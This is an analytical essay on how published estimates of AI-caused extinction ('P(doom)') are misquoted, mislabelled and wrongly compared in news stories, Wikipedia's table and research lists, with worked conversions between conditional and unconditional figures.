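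Hindustan Times makes the opposite mistake with Coxon, reporting that he claimed AI could end humanity "within the next decade" before quoting his words. The headline of International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* includes the date 2030, which is a fair reading of Coxon's phrase, and attaches no probability to it. A later Scripps News story uses "within the decade" and "within 10 years" in consecutive paragraphs.

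Other reports attributed the estimate to the wrong person. L'Express, a French-language Canadian outlet, says Coxon was convinced of a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gets both the speaker and the date wrong, although the summary below it credits Hubinger and gives his ten-year timeframe. Anyone collecting estimates from both L'Express and CBS News would count two Anthropic researchers who gave 10% when there was only one. They would also be misled about the forecaster's field, because Hubinger works on alignment and Coxon had worked on training models.

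The page summary of Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) goes further, saying that "some experts privately fear" a double-digit risk of extinction within a decade. Coxon wrote that senior people express fear in private, but he gave no figure. Hubinger gave a figure, but he is one person and he gave it publicly. The summary combines the two into a claim that neither of them made.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quotes the whole post, but her opening sentence gives a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans "in the future — without proper safeguards". This omits Hubinger's "more than" and his deadline, and adds a condition. Hubinger had said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but this was a reason for his estimate, not a condition on it. If there were a 60% chance that proper safeguards never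 arrive, and no danger if they do, a 10% risk without safeguards would be a 6% risk overall, while a 10% overall risk would mean a risk of about 17% without safeguards.

Scribner (2026) reports in the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* that researchers acknowledge a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a million. A CNN wire story, which Scripps News published as *‘Gambling with our lives’*, says Hubinger put the chance "under 10%", the reverse of what he wrote.

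### Hunches still have a wording

Shendruk mainly argues that each P(doom) figure is only "a hunch with a percent sign", and that averaging many experts' hunches produces one more hunch. She is right about the lack of data, but this also means that readers have no data to check an estimate against if its wording is wrong. A misprinted crash rate can be corrected from the records, whereas a reader who has only the newsletter's "by 2030" would have to find Hubinger's post.

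Her article also has a short table of P(doom) figures, with P(doom) defined as the chance that AI causes human extinction. The table gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But his 25%, as Axios quoted it in 2025, was the chance that things go "really, really badly". That could include many outcomes besides extinction, so his figure for extinction is presumably lower.

Scribner is more careful about definitions, explaining that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. But his article also includes a chart in which experts give dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, and it gives Hinton's 10–20% further down. A reader could conclude that a catastrophe within five years is likelier than Hinton thinks doom is at any time. The two figures are barely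 comparable, because the chart comes from the MIT study of 272 experts, in which $100 billion of damage is enough to count as a catastrophe.

### Wikipedia's table

In late November 2026, the table in Wikipedia's article on P(doom) gave figures for 39 people. It lists them alphabetically rather than ranking them, and the article warns that the predictions differ in outcome, time frame and condition. Each person has one main cell for the figure. About a third also have a footnote, and some of these are very informative. The most complete footnote explains that the "<1%" from a software engineer known as 15 refers to human extinction by 2100 because of AI, allowing for the human intervention that the engineer expects.

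Six other rows show how much can differ behind similar-looking numbers. The table below combines the footnotes with what the people themselves have said.

| Printed figure | Event | Condition | Horizon | Kind of credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, >10% | Human extinction | None stated | Ten years from September 2026 | Personal view, basis not given |
| Irving, 50% | Human extinction | Somebody creates superintelligence | None | Middle of a range he can't narrow |
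| Hinton, 10–20% and >50% | "The existential threat" | None stated | None stated | All-things-considered credence, then independent impression |
| Karnofsky, 10–90% | AI takeover | Transformative AI arrives very soon | None | Limits of what he thinks a reasonable person can believe |
| Bengio, 20% | A catastrophic outcome | None stated | Ten years for human-level AI, none for the catastrophe | Built from several inputs |
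| Christiano, 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Unclear | Ten years after powerful AI | Personal estimate |

The 10–90% attributed to Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, comes from a comment about other people's confidence, not an estimate of his own. The footnote quotes a 2022 essay in which he asks how people might align transformative AI if somebody developed it very soon. He calls this a "nearcast", a forecast that assumes the technology arrives in a world much like today's. He writes that he has little sympathy for anyone highly confident either way about an AI takeover in that situation, meaning anyone who puts the odds under 10% or over 90%. That leaves room for his own probability to be 15% or 85%.

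The range also assumes that the AI arrives almost immediately, when people would have had little time to prepare. To work out how much this scenario adds to overall risk, we would need to multiply the range by his probability that the AI arrives that early. If that probability were 20%, the scenario would contribute 2–18%, and we would still need to add the risk from later AI.

Geoffrey Irving started from the same two limits but took the middle as his own figure. According to Wikipedia's footnote, the figure applies if somebody creates artificial superintelligence and reflects his personal uncertainty. Without that note, he would appear five times as worried as Hubinger, though the two may largely agree.

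Yoshua Bengio's 20% dates from 2023. According to the footnote, his inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI or humans would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%:

50% × more than 50% = more than 25%

He must therefore have included something else that lowers the result, perhaps the chance that such an attack fails. If the 20% covers only human-level AI that arrives within the decade, his probability of catastrophe given that arrival is 20% ÷ 50%, or 40%, which is much closer to Irving's 50% than 20% is. His full probability would then be higher than 20%, since AI arriving later could also cause a catastrophe. The footnote doesn't make clear whether he left out that later risk or thought it negligible.

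Paul Christiano's 50% is rounded from his 46% estimate that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of powerful AI. The footnote describes this event correctly but then gives his probability of "human extinction" as about 20%, when his 20% was for the death of most humans.

Only Hinton's row, of these six, labels its figures by kind of credence. He would rank below Christiano if someone copied only the 10–20%, and above him if they copied only the ">50%".

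Rows without such notes are harder to interpret. Toby Ord's 10% appears without the hundred-year period or the response he expects, and is dated 2023, although he published it in 2020. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, has the same 10–90% as Karnofsky, with no footnote to show whether it means the same thing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a figure of 5–50% dated May 2025, which is when a Wikipedia editor consulted the source, a question-and-answer post from May 2011. The age of an estimate matters because people change their minds. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, is listed at ">80%" but was at about 20% two years earlier, according to a footnote.

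### Lists in research papers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ends with a list of twelve P(doom) figures, ordered roughly from highest to lowest. It gives Karnofsky's as 50%, which is the midpoint of the 10% and 90% in his remark about overconfidence, not a personal forecast. This places him slightly above Christiano, whose 46% appears without the event it refers to or its ten-year time limit. The review names Wikipedia among its sources for these figures, though Wikipedia's table may have been different in 2025.

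Taking the middle of a range is sometimes reasonable. If a forecaster says 10–30%, 20% is probably close to the single figure she would give. The midpoint doesn't work for Karnofsky's range because he was describing what other people could reasonably believe.

The review introduces the list with AI Impacts' 2023 result, calling it a mean 14.4% "extinction risk" within 100 years. The question also covered disempowerment, so the mean for extinction alone is presumably lower. The review does warn that many experts don't specify time frames, that "doom" varies in meaning, and that the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about alignment and institutions. But these warnings apply to the list as a whole, so a reader still can't tell which figures they affect, or in which direction.

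McAleese (2022) lists in one table three estimates of how likely superintelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe: 18% from a 2014 survey of experts, 5% from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, and 10% "in the 21st century" from Ord's book.

The 18% and the 5% are both conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, though the surveys defined it differently. Much of the gap between them could arise because the 18% is a mean and the 5% is a median. Answers to the 2022 version of the 2016 question had a median of 5% and a mean of 14%.

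McAleese's table lists Ord's unconditional estimate of 10%, but its heading is a question about what superintelligence would do, which calls for his conditional estimate of 20%. Using the 20% would make Ord look slightly more worried than the experts of 2014 instead of less worried.

McAleese says Ord's 10% estimate seems reasonable if superintelligence is very likely to arrive this century, and notes that it assumes people will put significant effort into safety. He then uses it as a floor for the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022. Since little alignment work existed that year, he reasons that the risk would be above 10% but below 90%, and settles on 50%. Ord's view would support a floor of at least 20%, because assuming that superintelligence was built in 2022 removes the uncertainty about whether it will arrive.

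The slip does little damage to McAleese's argument. He estimates that each year of alignment research cuts the risk by about one percentage point, while natural dangers such as asteroids add about 0.0001 points a year. The first figure is ten thousand times the second, so a floor of 20% in place of 10% makes no difference to the comparison, and he says he needs only the right order of magnitude. The slip would matter to someone who used the three figures in his table to show how far experts disagree.

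### Ord's one in six and the tournament

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Ord estimated a 16% total chance of extinction by 2100, 16 times the superforecasters' figure in the 2022 tournament and 2.5 times the domain experts'. Those ratios imply totals of about 1% and 6%.

Ord's one in six covers every kind of existential catastrophe until about 2120, while the tournament's totals cover only extinction until 2100. Both differences raise Ord's number relative to the tournament's, so the two ratios are too large.

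Ord didn't publish a total for extinction alone. His estimate would fall below the superforecasters' only if extinction by 2100 made up less than about 6% of his one in six, which is hard to believe because he counts engineered pandemics among the main risks. It would fall below the domain experts' if extinction made up less than about 38%, which is quite possible because more than half of his total is AI risk and he says an AI takeover needn't kill everyone. So Alexander's comparison is evidence of a real disagreement between Ord and the superforecasters, but not between Ord and the experts.

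The tournament's other category, the death of more than a tenth of humanity, doesn't match Ord's event any better. The superforecasters put the total chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 9%, and Ord's estimate of one in six is less than twice that. But a catastrophe of that size would not be existential in his sense if humanity recovered, and a permanent dystopia, which would be, could arrive without any mass death.

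For AI alone, whether Ord looks more worried than the tournament's AI experts depends on which of their categories his estimate is compared with. His 10% is more than three times their 3% for extinction but below their 12% for catastrophe.

Alexander had explained the tournament's definitions a few paragraphs earlier, and elsewhere he compares like with like. To see how the superforecasters might have updated after GPT-4, for example, he used the change in answers to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus with nearly the same wording as the tournament's catastrophe question. The remark about Ord is an aside, but he relies on it a little, since he found it awkward that both groups' estimates were so far from his own and from those of people he trusts, such as Ord.

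He had estimated a 33% chance of extinction from AI alone, twice Ord's total for existential catastrophe from every cause. After weighing the tournament, he lowered his estimate to 20–25%. If he had noticed that Ord might agree with the domain experts about extinction, he would have had one fewer person supporting a high estimate, and perhaps a reason to lower his own further.

### Which mistakes change the order

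A list or news report that repeats a forecaster's 10% estimate but describes a different event makes her sound more worried than she is if the new event is less likely than the one she estimated, and less worried if it is more likely.

| What changes | Makes the forecaster sound more worried | Makes the forecaster sound less worried |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | "By 2030" in place of "within ten years" | "In the future" in place of "within ten years" |
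| Condition | Irving's 50% without "if superintelligence exists" | Hubinger's figure with "without proper safeguards" |
| Event | Ord's existential catastrophe described as extinction | Hubinger's extinction figure listed as "doom" |

Hubinger's figure is for extinction alone, so it is too low for a list in which most people's figures cover any permanent loss of human control. Hubinger presumably also sees some chance that AI takes over and leaves people alive.

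Misreporting the number can also understate or overstate people's worry. Reporting ">10%" as 10% turns a minimum into an exact figure, so it understates the worry of anyone who meant 30%. Comparing one group's mean with another's median exaggerates the first group's worry.

If two forecasters both gave figures that assume superintelligence, and both think it equally likely to arrive, a list that leaves out the condition exaggerates their overall estimates in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The order can reverse if they disagree about how likely it is to arrive. Irving's 50% is 2.5 times Ord's 20%, so Ord would have the higher unconditional figure for a given date if he thought the technology more than 2.5 times as likely to arrive by then as Irving does.

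Reversals happen more easily when a comparison mixes conditional and unconditional figures. The newsletter that divided Samotsvety's 25% by its 38% mixed two answers from the same group, and McAleese's table mixes figures from three sources.

Some figures can be ranked even though their wording differs. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of power, with no time limit. Hubinger gives more than a 10% chance of extinction alone within ten years. Because his event is narrower and his deadline shorter, his answer to the survey question would also have to be above 10%, which makes him more worried than the median researcher. A reader who saw only the wire story's "under 10%" would conclude the opposite.

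## Which figures can be converted into one another

To turn one person's figure into an answer to someone else's question, we need to know all five things that determine its meaning. The table gives them for the main estimates. "Personal" means the forecaster judged the figure directly and didn't calculate it from a model.

| Estimate | Event | Condition | Horizon | Assumed response | Kind of credence | Figure |
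|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | None | About 2120 | What he expects | Personal, close to all-things-considered | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Humanity loses control of its future | AI surpasses humanity by about 2120 | About 2120 | What he expects | Personal, close to all-things-considered | 20% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | None | 2070 | What he expects | Model-derived | 5% |
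| Bates, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | AGI is invented | None | Not stated | Model-derived | 1.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, long collapse or total domination by AI | None | A few thousand years | Includes bans and oversight | Model-derived | At least 5% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | No earlier catastrophe | 2100 | Not stated | Personal, pooled | 25% |
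| Samotsvety, 2022 | Any existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by 2070 | None | Not stated | Personal, pooled | 38% |
| Beckstead, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI | AGI by 2070 | None | Not stated | Personal betting odds | 15% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Not stated | Personal, median | 10% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | None | 2100 | Not stated | Personal, median | 3% |
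| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | None | 2100 | Not stated | Personal, median | 0.38% |
| Concerned forecasters, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | None | 2100 | Not stated | Personal, median | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | None | 2100 | Not stated | Personal, median | 0.12% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Unclear | Ten years after powerful AI | What he expects | Personal | 46% |
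| Shah, 2019 | Extinction or similar, from AI working against humans | None | None | No more work by longtermists | Independent impression | 10% |
| Hinton, 2024 | "The existential threat" | None stated | None stated | Not stated | All-things-considered, then independent impression | 10–20%, above 50% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | Superintelligence is created | None | Not stated | Personal, middle of a range | 50% |
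| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | None stated | September 2036 | Not stated | Personal | Above 10% |

Every row is about harm that AI causes and that humanity couldn't easily undo, if at all. Every figure rests on somebody's judgement, because even the models use judgements as inputs. For twelve of the eighteen figures, the forecasters didn't say what response they were assuming. We can directly compare the figures from the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, and those from the concerned forecasters and sceptics, because the rows in each pair differ only in who answered.

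### Conversions that work

To make a conditional figure unconditional, we multiply it by the chance that the condition holds by the same date. The same forecaster must supply both numbers, at about the same time, with the same technology and response in mind. Ord's two rows qualify. He gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass humanity within his hundred years:

20% × 50% = 10%

The two events differ slightly, but apparently not enough to change the result.

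If a forecaster hasn't given a probability of AGI by the date in the condition, their probabilities for an earlier and a later date still put limits on the unconditional risk. Beckstead's 15% risk is conditional on AGI by 2070. He gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100, so his unconditional risk from AGI built by 2070 must lie between 3% and 9%.

It isn't safe to combine old figures with new ones. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano gave no new number there, so multiplying his 46% from 2023 by a current forecast of his would mix beliefs held three years apart.

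A forecaster's figure for one date is a minimum for their figure for any later date. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% by 2070 implies at least 5% by 2100, but we can't tell how much higher. A figure doesn't set a minimum for earlier dates, so Hubinger's ten-year figure doesn't support the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), which gives 10% for "this decade".

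The probability of extinction can't be higher than the probability of existential catastrophe, so Ord's figure for unaligned AI implies at most a 10% chance of extinction. Estimates for milder disasters also set upper limits. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article has a headline about whether AI will kill us all, but the forecast it cites is the Forecasting Research Institute's, for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave that a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was rapid. The median for extinction on the same assumption can't be higher than 10%, but it could be far lower.

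Upper and lower bounds also hold for group medians, provided each member's answers are consistent. For example, if every expert considers extinction no more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, the median probability of extinction can't exceed the median for the death of a tenth of humanity.

We can also combine limits. Extinction by 2036 would count as an existential catastrophe by 2100, so Hubinger's answer to the question the sceptics were asked would have to be above 10%, which is at least 80 times their median.

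### Conversions that fail

Someone who wants Irving's unconditional figure might borrow Ord's 50% for the arrival of AI that surpasses humanity:

50% × 50% = 25%

This isn't Irving's view or Ord's. Ord based his 50% on a 2016 survey, while Irving wrote in 2026 that the next two to ten years would determine the outcome, so he presumably thinks superintelligence is much more likely than that. If he put its probability at 90% by 2120, his own figure would be up to 45%, which would still include any deaths after 2120 because his 50% has no deadline.

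Taking the chance that such machines will exist from a survey is no safer. According to Portfolio, AI researchers' latest answers give a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated by 2098. A reader who thought such machines carried a 10% risk of quick catastrophe would get a 5% risk by 2042 from the first forecast and by 2098 from the second.

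Multiplying group medians fails too. The superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall answer was 1%.

If a forecaster never stated what response to the risk they assumed, nobody can remove that assumption from their estimate. Shah thought longtermists' work would halve the risk, but we can't double Hubinger's 10% to get his figure "without safety work" unless we know he shared Shah's view of that work. The same people's other answers don't reveal what they assumed. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander notes that 72% of the AI researchers wanted more priority for safety research, but they may have expected something quite different when they estimated the risk.

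The probability of AI catastrophe without safety work may not be well defined, as a reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). For asteroids, we can leave out human activity and estimate how often one would hit. Climate change also has a natural baseline, because a company with no incentive to cut emissions doesn't cut them. But AI companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them, and nobody can say which part of that work is "safety". Forecasters can still compare two named policies, as Williams and colleagues' experts did with safeguards against epidemics, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk. But forecasters need a definition of "no mitigation" before they can estimate the risk under it.

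### How much of the spread is wording

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from less than 0.01% to 99.9%, a ten-thousandfold range. A person's or group's estimate usually changes much less than that when one part of the question changes. Ord's estimate doubles when he assumes that advanced AI is developed, and Shah's doubles when he assumes that longtermists do no more work. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction and a 12% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die, a fourfold difference.

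If changes of this size applied to one forecaster, they would multiply her figure by 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. She could say 2% in the narrowest framing and 32% in the widest without changing her mind. Most figures in the table are in or near that range, so wording could explain much of the difference between them.

Some rewordings change the answers less. AI Impacts' four questions in 2023 gave means from 9% to 19.4%, and the share of researchers who answered 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as saying that it asked in different ways for robustness and got "consistent answers", which is fair if "consistent" means that the answers agree to within a factor of about two. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) presents 37.8% and 51.4% as the range of uncertainty about a single proportion, but they are results for different questions.

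A very long horizon has a much larger effect. The sceptics' median was 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 and 30% for a wider set of bad outcomes by 3023.

Large gaps remain even when people answer identical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more, 48 times as high. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

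The concerned forecasters' 20% is about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The question didn't specify the response to the danger, but different assumptions about it could explain the whole gap only if the sceptics expected a response that removed more than 99% of the danger the concerned group still saw. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, but ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain this gap either, because the sceptics studied them for weeks and hardly changed their forecasts.

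When two published figures differ by a factor of five or less, readers should check the wording before concluding that the forecasters disagree. A fiftyfold difference probably reflects a real disagreement, unless the time horizons are centuries apart.

### Better ways to state an estimate

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King recommends dropping the term. He would tell people who understand probability exactly which future events the number covers, and tell everyone else something like "It's risky", because attaching a percentage to an already strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. He also thinks that a high P(doom) has become a way to signal membership in the group of people who worry about AI.

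A reader replied that calling AI risky invites the response that every technology is risky and we're still alive, and that answering this requires probabilities. King agreed that probabilities were fine at that point, since the other person would have raised the subject.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay proposed splitting P(doom) into P(AGI) and P(doom given AGI). Someone else doubted that this would make the numbers more reliable. Neither probability has a track record, and people who predict doom are asking for resources now and don't expect to be around to collect if they are right.

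Splitting the number adds no evidence, but it can show where a disagreement lies. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters gave nearly the same chance that somebody would build powerful AI by 2100, so arguing about that would have been a waste of their time. The split works only if both halves have the same date. For the hypothetical forecaster with six values of P(doom), a complete statement would need only a few sentences:

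"I think there's an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI by 2100. If they do, and people do the safety work I expect, I think there's a 20% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by then. That makes a 16% chance overall. I've allowed for the views of people who disagree with me."

Yudkowsky spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for advanced AI at parties, and he thinks P(doom) took over the same psychological role. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggests instead asking people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers would specify the response to AI risk that most of the forecasters in the table left unstated. They wouldn't show whether people expect that policy to be adopted, so they can't replace an unconditional forecast.

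Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for careful examination of the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the mathematics. Carlsmith's report already does this for one route. Dividing the route into steps showed which ones his reviewers disagreed about, but did not resolve the disagreement.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that a single number is still useful for talking to the public. It agrees that specialists should discuss how the world might survive and how likely various events are given others. But most people have never heard the arguments or learned how worried the specialists are. Giving them an honest estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone shows them that the subject deserves attention, and asking for their own estimate creates an opening to ask why. That seems right for a first conversation, as long as nobody then uses the number in calculations.

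### Numbers without a tested method

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no change in wording would make these estimates reliable. They reposted their 2024 essay in 2026 because P(doom) had become so prominent, and said that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

The essay rejects using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution in place of the missing past cases, because neither is evidence of whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on judgement, and the essay describes such subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong also takes judgement, because no model can calculate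 the probability of its own error.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record could help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better, so a habit of exaggerating tiny risks would be undetectable.

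The number of questions needed is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. About five of the events would happen, compared with the ten implied by the second forecaster's figures. A track record on rare events could therefore reveal the second forecaster's habit of overestimating, although skill at forecasting floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

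Even well-defined probabilities can mislead. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts when they call a risk "negligible", and that readers interpret such words very differently. Her example of what numbers add contains a mistake. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a major AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the overall risk must be at least ten times the starting figure. The mistake supports her case, because nobody could have caught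 it if she had written "negligible" and "quite worrying" instead.

Checks like this can prove that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not that a consistent set is right. Ord's 20% × 50% = 10% is correct arithmetic, but as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out, nobody can test either input. That is a good reason not to treat such figures as measurements in a cost-benefit calculation.

Their objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones. A reader asked how they could be so unsure of the risk and still claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. In the essay, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That principle concerns who has to justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

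They also don't object to all numbers about disasters. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they credit effective altruists' expected-value calculations with showing how little governments spend on preparing for pandemics, for which past outbreaks provide evidence. For AI, they recommend policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible. A policy worth its cost at the sceptics' 0.12% should also be worth it at the concerned group's 20%, but a 20% risk might justify doing far more.
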